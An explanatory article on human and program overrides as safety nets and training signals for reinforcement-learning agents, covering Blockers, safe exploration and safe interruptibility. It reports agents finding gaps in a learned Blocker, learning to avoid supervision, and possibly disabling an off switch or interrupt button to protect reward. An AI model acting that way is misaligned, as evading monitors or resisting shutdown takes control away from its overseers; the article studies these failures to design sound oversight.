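# Human override as a safety net and as a training signal for learning agents

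## What an override does, and the two uses made of it

An override, or intervention, is an act by a supervisor that changes what a learner does. For example, a driving instructor in a car with dual controls has a second brake pedal. When the learner fails to notice a cyclist, the instructor presses it and the car slows, whatever the learner intended. British rules rely on this for motorway lessons, where learners may drive only with an approved instructor and in a car with dual controls, according to the government guidance *Supervise a learner driver*.

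The instructor's braking prevents a crash, but it may not teach the learner anything. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, sets separate requirements for safety and learning in its *National standard for driver and rider training*. Instructors must act in time when a learner has missed a hazard or cannot respond to it safely. They must also leave the learner better equipped for such hazards in future, and know how to give feedback about risk without increasing "fear-based responses". *Managing safety*, Safe Driving for Life's advice page for instructors, adds that they should explain why they stepped in as soon as possible afterwards. Without an explanation, the learner may conclude that they were going too fast, or that dealing with cyclists is the instructor's job.

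The same two uses arise when the learner is a machine. Engineers who train robots and software agents by trial and error often have a supervisor, either a person or a program standing in for one. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, compared this supervisor with the safety driver in a self-driving car, who watches the road and takes control if an accident looks imminent. The override serves as a *safety net* when it prevents harm while the agent acts, and as a *training signal* when it becomes data used to change the agent's behaviour. A single override can do both. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robot arms, the operator holds down a button that pauses the robot's own control and then steers the arm, by hand or with an input device. The software logs everything from that interval as corrective data and adds it to the data for later training.

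### How an agent learns from reward

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning. For example, a robot might carry parcels across an office building. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, here its location, and its *actions* are the moves it can make. After each move it receives a *reward*, a number its designers set, such as −1 for every move to discourage delay, a large positive number for a delivery and a large negative one for a fall down the stairs. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing that policy to increase its total reward. Designers usually *discount* later rewards, so that a delivery now is worth more than the same delivery in an hour. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one move away counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward two moves away for 0.81.

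Many algorithms work through *action values*, or Q-values. An action value is the total discounted reward that the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest value and occasionally tries a random one, since otherwise it could never discover that something else works better. After each move it corrects its estimate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × value of the next action − old value)

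The learning rate sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the robot is at a junction where a short corridor leads past an open stairwell. Its current value for "take the corridor" is 4, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. It takes the corridor, receives a reward of −1 and arrives at the stairwell. There, its table has a value of 10 for "straight on" and −50 for "swerve", which leads down the stairs.

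Q-learning, the best-known *off-policy* method, always uses the higher of these two numbers as the value of the next action in the formula. The sum is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the estimate moves halfway from 4 to 8, giving 6. Sarsa, an *on-policy* method whose name is short for "state, action, reward, state, action", uses the value of the action that the agent actually chooses next. If the robot goes straight on, the result is again 6. If it swerves in one of its random experiments, the sum is −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46, and the estimate drops from 4 to −21.

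Over many trips the gap settles down but does not close. If the robot swerves on one visit in ten, the average value of its next action is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the corridor is worth about −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 under Sarsa, compared with 8 under Q-learning. If the long way round is worth 5, the Q-learning robot prefers the corridor and the Sarsa robot prefers the detour. Both corridor values are correct, 8 for a robot that will stop experimenting and 2.6 for one that keeps swerving. Off-policy learning estimates the value of the best policy whatever the agent did, while on-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour the agent followed. An override changes what the agent does, so the choice between the two methods matters a good deal for what the agent learns from being supervised.

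### Why trial and error conflicts with avoiding catastrophe

Unless a designer wrote the −50 into the robot's table, the robot learned it by falling down the stairs, probably more than once.

That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) deals with cases where it is not. It defines an action as catastrophic if the supervisor deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, including at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once. The problem is worst for model-free agents, which learn values from experience without building a model of the world. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. A large penalty for catastrophes does not prevent the first one. Nor can the designer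 just switch exploration off, because an agent that only repeats what has worked so far may stay stuck with poor behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn how to fly.

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all formal work on sequential decisions assumes every error is recoverable, for instance because rewards have a lower limit or because the environment resets after each attempt. An agent can then try everything and make up the losses later, but if some errors are irrecoverable, a single blind experiment can be ruinous. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an action whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They construct a case in which the reward for committing falls steadily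 as situations grow less familiar and the average unfamiliarity is infinite. Any agent that always commits on its first step then has an infinite expected loss compared with the best choice.

They also cite the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and nothing indicates which is which. However clever the agent is, it can only guess unless it has some outside knowledge.

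*Safe exploration* means trying new actions in order to learn, without causing unacceptable harm. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which, with high probability, every state the agent visits throughout the run must score at or above a safety threshold. The agent begins inside a set of states that its designers know to be safe. It adds a new state only if a nearby state is safe by a wide enough margin, given a limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead confines the agent's behaviour during training to a safe set, though according to the paper, a small probability of leaving the set remains in practice.

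Both methods need someone to define beforehand what counts as safe, at least for a starting region. That seems feasible for a robot in a corridor but much less so for a car in a city. Langlois and Everitt (2021) note in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that a human overseer may interrupt the agent instead when unsafe states are hard to specify formally. The overseer's judgement then replaces the written definition, so nobody has to list every way of hitting a pedestrian, provided the overseer recognises the danger in time to act.

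### Kinds of override, and the two actions in every record

A supervisor who *blocks* replaces a single action. In the scheme Saunders and colleagues tested on Atari games, a person sees the state and the agent's chosen action, and sends a safe action to the environment if the chosen one would be catastrophic. A *stop* ends the run, as when an instructor breaks off a lesson. In a *takeover*, the supervisor controls the agent for a while and then hands control back. With *refusal of approval*, the agent prepares an action and waits, and the action is not carried out if the supervisor says no. This works when the situation won't change during the wait, as is often true for a software agent about to run a command, but not when a vehicle is skidding. The available equipment also limits how a supervisor can intervene. DVSA notes that a motorcycle instructor can usually intervene only by two-way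 radio, and that a sudden alarm over it may distract the rider.

Some of these acts give a learner more information than others. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor by two functions, one for when the person intervenes and one for how the person then acts. A takeover provides evidence about both, because it shows when the person intervened and supplies behaviour to compare with the agent's own. A stop or refusal alone shows only when the person intervened.

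Every override also separates the *proposed action*, which the agent chose, from the *executed action*, which the environment received. Normally the two are identical. In the standard model, the agent's policy π determines the probability of taking action a in state s, written π(a | s). Langlois and Everitt replace this with P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The two probabilities are equal when there is no supervisor.

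Confusing the proposed action with the one carried out can do real damage. Suppose a new robot at the stairwell has never swerved, so its value for swerving is still 0. It proposes to swerve, but the supervisor sends it straight on. Going straight turns out to be worth 10, counting the reward and the discounted value of what follows. If the software credits this result to the proposed action, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of swerving rises from 0 to 5. After one rescue, the robot has learned that heading for the stairs is fairly good, and this kind of error is one cause of dependence on being rescued.

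Crediting the executed action avoids the false lesson but leaves the value of swerving unchanged at 0. The supervisor prevented the fall, which was the only experience that could have taught this robot that falls are bad. Liaw and Plaut's agent faces the same limit, because when it abstains it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed. When a safety net works perfectly, the only remaining evidence of danger is that somebody intervened.

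### What a learner can do with an override

A learning agent can disregard an override and learn as though no supervisor existed. A developer may want this, because an agent that takes account of its supervisor may find that it gets more reward by avoiding supervision. Langlois and Everitt looked for learning rules that give the agent no such incentive and found that Q-learning is one. They also found an on-policy variant of Sarsa that ends up behaving as Q-learning does, so whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it adapts to overrides.

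Another option is to count the override as a penalty. Saunders and colleagues do this alongside blocking, so the agent receives a negative reward for an action it proposed but never carried out. The robot at the stairwell would then learn to rate swerving lower without having fallen. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier robot-learning method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The person's correction need not be close to optimal, which helps when the person is clumsy. But a penalty doesn't show the agent what it should have done.

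A human's correction contains an action that the learner can copy. *BEE* (2026) separates methods that imitate the human's action from those that draw reward or value information from the intervention. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the software stores the motion the robot planned but never carried out, and pairs it with the motion the human executed from the same position over the same length of time. Training then favours the human's motion over the robot's. Every method that copies the human assumes that the human's action is worth copying.

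Finally, the agent can ask before it acts, so that the supervisor judges the action before it can cause harm. Liaw and Plaut accept that such a supervisor, whom they call a mentor, can prevent irreparable errors, but they doubt that every deployed system can have one.

Which of these a developer should choose depends on facts about the supervisor, the learning rule and the conditions of deployment that can't be learned from the override alone. Teegavarapu and colleagues watched eight people supervise a simulated robot arm through 24 training runs, and found that they tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was, on average, hardly worse than its actions at other moments, so a penalty on that action may well punish the wrong one. The people's corrections were also often poor, and worse than demonstrations of the same tasks. The learning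 rule may credit a rescue to the action that made it necessary. After deployment, a policy that copes with a supervisor at hand may meet the same stairwell with nobody watching.

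## Blocking dangerous actions while an agent learns

The most direct way to keep a robot out of a stairwell is to block the move and penalize the robot for proposing it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a short program that does this by sitting between an agent and its environment. In the paper's example, the agent moves on a grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and entering a lava pit gives −200. If the agent proposes a step into lava, the program withholds the action from the environment and returns the agent's current square with a reward of −200 or lower. Nothing marks this as an intervention, so in the agent's data it looks like bumping into a wall with a penalty of at least 200.

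In the stairwell example, this fixes the problem of a rescued robot keeping a value of 0 for swerving. If the learning rate and discount factor are unchanged and going straight has a value of 10, one blocked swerve lowers the value of swerving from 0 to 0.5 × (−200 + 0.9 × 10) = −95.5.

The program also stores every refused move in a table. Once the agent has attempted each deadly move, the table is complete and the program can refuse those moves without the person's help.

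The supervisor also doesn't have to know the best action. If the supervisor can estimate the value of every action to within some margin β, Abel and colleagues' rule is to block any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. The rule may allow some bad actions, but none whose true value is more than 4β below the best. With β = 5, a supervisor at the stairwell might rate going straight on as low as 5 (its true value is 10) and swerving as high as −45 (its true value is −50). The rule still blocks the swerve, because the estimates differ by 50 and the threshold is 10. William Saunders argues informally in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that it is often easier to check that an action is safe than to specify the best one.

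Abel and colleagues tested the idea with a program in place of a human supervisor, because using a person would have been too slow. In a simplified version of Pong, they set a speed limit for the paddle and compared an agent that the program blocked from exceeding the limit with one that only lost points for speeding. After 400,000 actions, the second agent played almost as well as the first, but its total reward over the whole run was about five times worse. Blocking therefore helped mainly by preventing losses while the agent learned.

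### From a table to a Blocker

A table works for a grid but fails for an agent that sees through a camera, because the same image almost never occurs twice. Abel and colleagues suggested in an appendix that a classifier could replace the table. Saunders and colleagues, two of whom were also on Abel's team, built one.

1. A person watches every frame of a game that the researchers have slowed down. The person replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one, and a penalty replaces the agent's reward.
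2. The software records each situation and proposed action, with a label that says whether the person blocked it.
3. After about 4.5 hours the game pauses. The researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions, and check it on recordings they have held back.
4. The Blocker takes the person's place and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker goes on blocking and penalising for as long as the agent acts.

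Letting a catastrophe through is a worse mistake for a Blocker than stopping a harmless action, because the Blocker exists to prevent catastrophes and an unnecessary block slows learning only a little. The network gives each action a score, and the researchers can start with a blocking threshold so low that many harmless actions are stopped too. They then raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

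Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to define what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level. They chose these because a last-moment correction is enough to prevent each one. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car with a lot of momentum, where the supervisor must see the danger well before the crash. The Atari experiments therefore tested blocking under favourable conditions.

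In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the scheme cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but this does not meet the researchers' standard, under which even one catastrophe is too many.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents with other architectures and another learning algorithm, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone. A developer could reuse one person's 4.5 hours of work for many agents, at least where the catastrophe is as simple as a paddle in the wrong place.

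### How an agent found the gap in a Blocker

Results were worse in Road Runner because of a quirk in its scoring. If the bird dies at the right moment on the first level, the player repeats part of that level, which earns a half-trained agent more points than going on to the second. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the agent towards dying on purpose.

An early version of the Blocker seemed to prevent this. Deaths stayed rare until about 16 million frames into training, when the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had started running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger.

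The researchers looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker. They corrected labels for twenty minutes and then retrained the Blocker, which lowered the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The small effort needed for the repair is encouraging, but the way the failure arose is less so. The agent receives a penalty when the Blocker catches a deliberate death and gains points when the Blocker misses one, so training makes the missed kind more frequent. The agent's ordinary exploration therefore works as a search for the Blocker's mistakes. A test on recorded data can't measure this risk, because the data was recorded before the agent found the gap. Months without an incident would also be weak evidence of safety if the agent is still learning and still stands to gain from what the Blocker forbids.

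### Penalties without blocking

If the penalty teaches the agent to avoid catastrophes, the blocking might be needed only at the start. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a comparison agent. A person blocked its catastrophic actions during the first phase, as before. After that it still received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than all the reward an episode could bring, so no catastrophe could ever pay. (The algorithm used for Space Invaders shrank every reward to +1 or −1, which made so large a penalty impossible there.)

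This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but in all three games its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the protected Pong agent *proposed* the forbidden move, which is the number of catastrophes it would have caused without the Blocker. Long after mastering the game, it still proposed the move 0.012 times per episode, or about once every 80 episodes. Chance was one possible cause, because the agent picks its actions at random according to probabilities and might occasionally draw a bad one. But when the researchers made it always take its most probable action, the rate rose to 0.079. They then set the learning rate to zero so that the policy could no longer change, and proposals of the forbidden move fell to 0.003 per episode with random choice and to 0 without it.

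That points to *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones. A network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights, so each update for situations the agent now meets also slightly changes its behaviour in situations it no longer meets. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen gets no new penalties there, so nothing reinforces what it learned about avoiding it. In the Pong agent's network, the probability of the forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability is near 0.3, the agent soon tries the action, is penalised, and learns to avoid it again. *Q&A with William Saunders* calls this the "Sisyphean curse" and notes that it repeats for as long as training continues.

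So a long run without blocked actions doesn't justify removing the Blocker while the agent is still learning, because during such a run the agent gets no reminders of which actions to avoid. It is safer to stop the learning first, and probably the random choice of actions too, before considering removing the Blocker. Even this may not be enough outside Pong. The zero comes from one simple game that looks much the same in every episode, whereas a frozen policy in a car would sooner or later meet a street unlike any in its training. An agent that has to keep learning after deployment needs its Blocker for as long as it learns.

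### Why a careful agent costs its supervisor more time

Before the Blocker can take over, somebody has to produce its training data. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes with a short formula:

supervisor's time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation on average. The agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

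The middle number, observations per attempt, was low only because the agent was a beginner and often tried to enter the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If attempts had been this rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of round-the-clock work, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

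The override's two uses, as a training signal and as a safety net, conflict here. The penalty trains the agent to attempt fewer dangerous actions, but the Blocker needs examples of those attempts to learn what to block. A careful agent can produce hours of recordings that contain hardly any. Saunders and colleagues point out that agents that learn faster can make this worse, because they stop attempting dangerous actions sooner.

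In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the person had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it got no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, and collecting examples of it shooting at them would have taken an estimated 70 hours. To avoid this, the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

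That trick depends on knowing where the dangers are and being able to put the agent there. In another Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall off, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale even to other Atari games. They proposed remedies including agents that seek out catastrophes early, labels that explain what was wrong, and a system that calls the person back only for unfamiliar situations. The last of these raises the separate problem of when an agent should ask for help.

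Robotics researchers have since found an easier way to get examples, which is to stage the failures. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on three tasks, such as pushing a supposedly fragile object to a spot behind a wall without hitting the wall. Beforehand, a person steered the arm by remote control into failures it was likely to encounter, and also recorded some successful attempts and some recoveries from near-failures. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The team used the recordings to train a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead and a recovery policy that takes over when the model predicts one. During 50 training episodes per task, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures that needed a person to fix than it did with the same learning method without this protection.

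An hour is far less than 110 days, but staging supplies only the failures that somebody thought of, and nobody would have staged the Road Runner agent waiting in its corner. Staging also means deliberately causing the failure, or something very like it. That is fine for a ball that rolls out of bounds, but for a car and a pedestrian it would require a dummy or a simulator.

The routine work of correcting a robot has also become easier to automate. *UniIntervene++* compares its approach with HIL-SERL, a widely used method in which an operator corrects a robot arm while it trains. Across five tasks, the operator had control for 54.03% of HIL-SERL's training steps. In *UniIntervene++*, software decides when to step in and makes most of the corrections, and the operator's share fell to 0.77%. Software and operator together controlled 56.04% of the steps, so the robot needed about as much help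 as under HIL-SERL. The operator remained as a backup and stepped in mainly early in training, when the robot's partly trained policy could enter unsafe states. The lower human share means less work for the operator, but does not by itself mean that fewer things went wrong.

### Recent counts of failures during training

The Atari agents date from 2017, and we can infer little about current systems from their exact numbers. More recent experiments have counted failures during training with and without a supervisor who can take over. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for driving in the MetaDrive simulator, using 20 training scenarios full of traffic and obstacles. A person watched on a screen and could take over at any time with a steering wheel.

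Three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and DSAC) trained without a supervisor for a million steps each. Four other methods let a person take over and trained for 50,000 steps. They differ in how they learn from the person, and the last, H-DSAC, is the team's own extension of DSAC. The final row shows results for a person who drove throughout.

| Method | Share of steps under human control | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Success rate in later tests |
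|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45.1 | 44% |
| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 | 73% |
| DSAC | none | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 70% | 50,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 30% |
| IWR | 74% | 50,000 | 49 | 1.0 | 70% |
| PVP | 31% | 50,000 | 34 | 0.7 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 30% | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Person alone | 100% | 50,000 | 23 | 0.5 | 97% |

DSAC had 7,440 collisions and H-DSAC had 32, a factor of about 230, but DSAC drove twenty times as far. Per step, the difference is roughly twelvefold. A company that wants a trained driver at the end cares about the total, and H-DSAC reached a slightly higher success rate with far fewer collisions. The rate per step is a better guide to how much protection a supervisor gives at any one moment. The twelvefold difference probably understates this protection, because DSAC's average includes a long late stretch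 in which it presumably drove better than at the start.

The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the takeovers themselves, because H-DSAC also learns from the person's actions and uses no reward from the simulator. Some of the reduction in collisions came from the person stepping in, and some came from the agent learning faster.

The last row of the table shows that the person crashed 23 times while driving alone, so a supervisor of this quality could hardly have prevented every collision. Thirty-two collisions are few by the standards of reinforcement learning, but if a collision counts as a catastrophe in the strict sense, the safety net failed 32 times.

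Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle for 100,000 steps on the campus roads of Tianjin University, with a driver who could override it by pressing a button or using the wheel and pedals. Takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps and then declined, but they jumped again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle began to meet more pedestrians, cyclists and cars. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route alone. The Atari work would lead one to expect such a jump, and a supervisor who had left during the quiet period would have missed the harder part of the training.

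Staying alert through the quiet periods is hard. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, note that the supervisor in such schemes must watch the entire training process, guess where the agent is heading and react at once. Their system takes over some of the guessing by drawing the agent's predicted path on the screen, so that the person can see a crash coming and step in before the agent reaches the dangerous spot. This addresses the catastrophes that a last-moment correction can't avert, which Saunders and colleagues left out of their tests. It works only as far ahead as the system can predict the path accurately.

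### When the rescuer is a program

A program can supervise millions of steps without getting tired. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated walking robots, each with a separate controller that had already learned to stand and regain its balance. Whenever the robot's body tilted or sank too far, this controller took over until the robot was upright again. The team measured the reduction in falls compared with robots trained by PPO for the same number of steps without a rescuing controller. They also calculated how much of that reduction remained after counting the falls the rescuing controller had while learning to balance. The figures are averages over ten runs.

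| Simulated robot | Falls without a rescuer | Falls with a rescuer | Reduction | Reduction after counting the rescuer's own falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The final column is the relevant one for a robot that will be trained only once, on real hardware and from scratch. In that case, much of the danger has moved to an earlier stage of the work. The larger reductions apply to a developer who already has a reliable rescuer or will use the same one for many robots. A human supervisor has this advantage because they have already learned to drive or handle objects.

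The results also depend on how good the rescuer is. For a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, the team had only controllers that failed its reliability check. When these controllers did the rescuing, the robot fell about three times as often as it did with no rescuer, and it did not learn to walk properly. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a rescuer succeeds before training begins. They also treat the rescuer as a permanent part of the system. On the Go1, it was still active about 5% of the time at the end of training.

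Ant's rescuer was mediocre, and 8.7% of its interventions still ended in a fall. The team also gave this rescuer to two learners it had adapted from published methods. Those fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, compared with 37,600 for the robot that had no rescuer, and they barely learned the task. The rescuer intervened under the same conditions for all three learners, which differed in how they used the data from each rescue. *SafeExplorer* leaves out the rescuer's steps when it works out which of the robot's own actions to reinforce, and it imitates the rescuer only where the rescue succeeded. The other two credited the rescuer's steps to the action the robot had proposed, the same error that taught the robot at the stairwell to value swerving.

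## Whether the learning rule ignores overrides or adapts to them

Overrides can change what an agent learns even when nobody intends them as a training signal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so its reward is 1, compared with 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the walk to the door, the average reward for going outside is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

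The designer chose sensible rewards and the person had a good reason to step in, but the robot has stopped doing its most important job. An agent with more options might instead disable the off switch to protect its reward. The learning rule largely determines whether either happens.

### What safe interruptibility means

If a shutdown looks to the robot like an event in the world, the robot will learn about it as it learns about anything else that costs reward. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an override as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour. Their model has three parts. A function I determines when an override should begin. A number θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent then obeys. An interruption policy π-INT determines what the agent does while overridden, such as stepping back from a cliff. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it executes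 action a in state s is

θ × I(s) × π-INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

An agent is *safely interruptible* if overrides don't harm what it eventually learns. More exactly, for every choice of I and π-INT, there must be a schedule on which θ rises towards 1 while the agent's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for the task without overrides. The agent should end up acting as if nobody will override it again, so the warehouse robot would keep walking out into the rain.

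Policy documents now use "interruptibility" differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. This requirement applies to the override mechanism, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's applies to what the agent learns when someone uses it. The warehouse robot, for example, learns to stay inside even though its button works perfectly.

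A small example shows why maximising reward under overrides isn't enough. The agent starts in state 1, where action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves it in state 1, and action *a* earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action *a* would earn 1, but an override forces the agent to take *b*, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without overrides, the best policy is always *a*, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Suppose that overrides in state 2 succeed at least half the time. Always choosing *a* is then worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75, a bound that assumes no overrides after the agent's first visit to state 2. Always choosing *b* is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets will therefore stay in state 1, where nobody can override it. However long it trains, its policy remains worth 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted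 policy, so it isn't safely interruptible.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa does not

The robot at the stairwell shows how the learning rule determines whether an agent ignores overrides or adapts to them. Suppose a supervisor there sends the robot back half the time, and being sent back is worth 0. Going straight on is still worth 10 and the long way round 5, and we leave out the robot's random experiments.

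Q-learning uses only the value of the best next action, so its value for the corridor stays at 8 and the robot keeps taking it. Sarsa uses the value of the action that is actually taken next, which is the supervisor's half the time. Its value for the corridor is −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 3.5, so the Sarsa robot takes the long way round, out of the supervisor's sight.

Orseau and Armstrong prove both results for finite environments with bounded rewards. Their small fix to Sarsa, called *Safe Sarsa*, updates using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an override has just replaced that action. In the stairwell example, this restores the value of 8.

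Orseau and Armstrong then extend the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They offer this agent as a counterexample to some writers' argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. It does show that great learning ability doesn't by itself imply resistance. The guarantee is weak, though, because it covers only the agent's long-run average performance and constrains little of what the agent might do in the meantime.

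### A button that sometimes fails

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever. An override that always succeeds could prevent this, so θ, the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, has to start below 1 and rise slowly. Orseau and Armstrong state explicitly that θ is not the chance that somebody presses the button.

One schedule sets θ, the probability that the button works, to 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the button fails about 14% of the time after a thousand steps, 7% after a million and 5% after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but lets the agent explore less where people override it. A button that sometimes fails is hard to reconcile with the Singapore Consensus's demand that people can stop an agent at any point.

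Riedl and Harrison (2017) object in *Enter the Matrix* that developers have to find a slow enough schedule by experiment. They propose a different button, which switches the agent's sensor data to data from a simulation and sends the agent's commands to a simulated robot while a person steers the real one. The agent continues to collect reward in the simulation, so the override doesn't reduce its reward.

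The person may have moved the real robot far from its work, so when they hand back control, one copy of the agent keeps learning in the simulation while another, which doesn't learn, steers the real robot. The software waits until the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward seen so far before it ends the simulation and copies what the agent has learned into the real robot.

Riedl and Harrison illustrate the problem in a grid where the agent earns 10 points for each step at its workplace and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. In a trial of 1,000 steps, it earned 9,967 points without interruptions. When interruptions began only after training, it earned 5,655 and left the interrupt button alone, since it had never learned that disabling it would help. An agent that learned during the interruptions could gain roughly the 4,312-point difference by disabling the button.

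The scheme depends on an accurate simulation. The agent may learn to avoid the button if work is harder in the simulation than in reality, or to press it if work is easier. A small grid is easy to simulate exactly, but a street with pedestrians is not, and a reliable button matters more there.

### Why a perfectly blocked action goes unlearned

The requirement to try every action forever also affects safe exploration, because the proofs depend on how often the agent *executes* each action. Occasionally proposing random actions normally guarantees exploration, but Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent doing this may still fail to explore when something else determines which actions it carries out.

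If the learning rule credits only the executed action, the value of a blocked swerve stays at its initial value even after a million visits, as in the example of the robot rescued at the stairwell.

The robot's behavior then depends on the starting values its designer happened to choose. If the value of swerving started at 0, the robot goes straight on, because that is worth 10. If all values started at 20, a common way to encourage exploration, the value of going straight falls to 10 with experience while the value of swerving stays at 20, so the robot proposes a swerve on every visit. Without the supervisor, the robot that started at 20 falls down the stairs on its next visit, and the one that started at 0 falls when it happens to try a swerve at random.

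A leaky block would cure the second robot quickly. With a learning rate of 0.5, one fall worth −50 lowers the value of swerving from 20 to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−50) = −15. But the guarantee that all the values become correct needs more than one fall. In another of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, both the rate of random experiments and the failure rate of the button can be set to 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. If an experiment picks one of two actions at random and the robot otherwise prefers to go straight, the chance of a fall on the nth visit is

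1/2 × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n)

Over the first million visits this adds up to about seven falls. Each tenfold increase in visits adds roughly one more, so the total grows without limit. The proof requires this, because if the expected number of falls were finite, the robot would eventually stop trying the action.

Under the strict definition of catastrophe that Saunders and colleagues use, even the first fall is unacceptable. The proofs also hold only if the agent can get from any state to any other, so a robot that falls must be able to climb back up. They don't cover the irrecoverable errors that concern Liaw and Plaut. Safe interruptibility is therefore a more useful guarantee for the robot in the rain, where each failure of the button does little harm, than for a car approaching a pedestrian.

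With a neural network, however, training on other actions can raise or lower the value of a blocked one, and without a fall nothing corrects the change.

### When several agents learn at once

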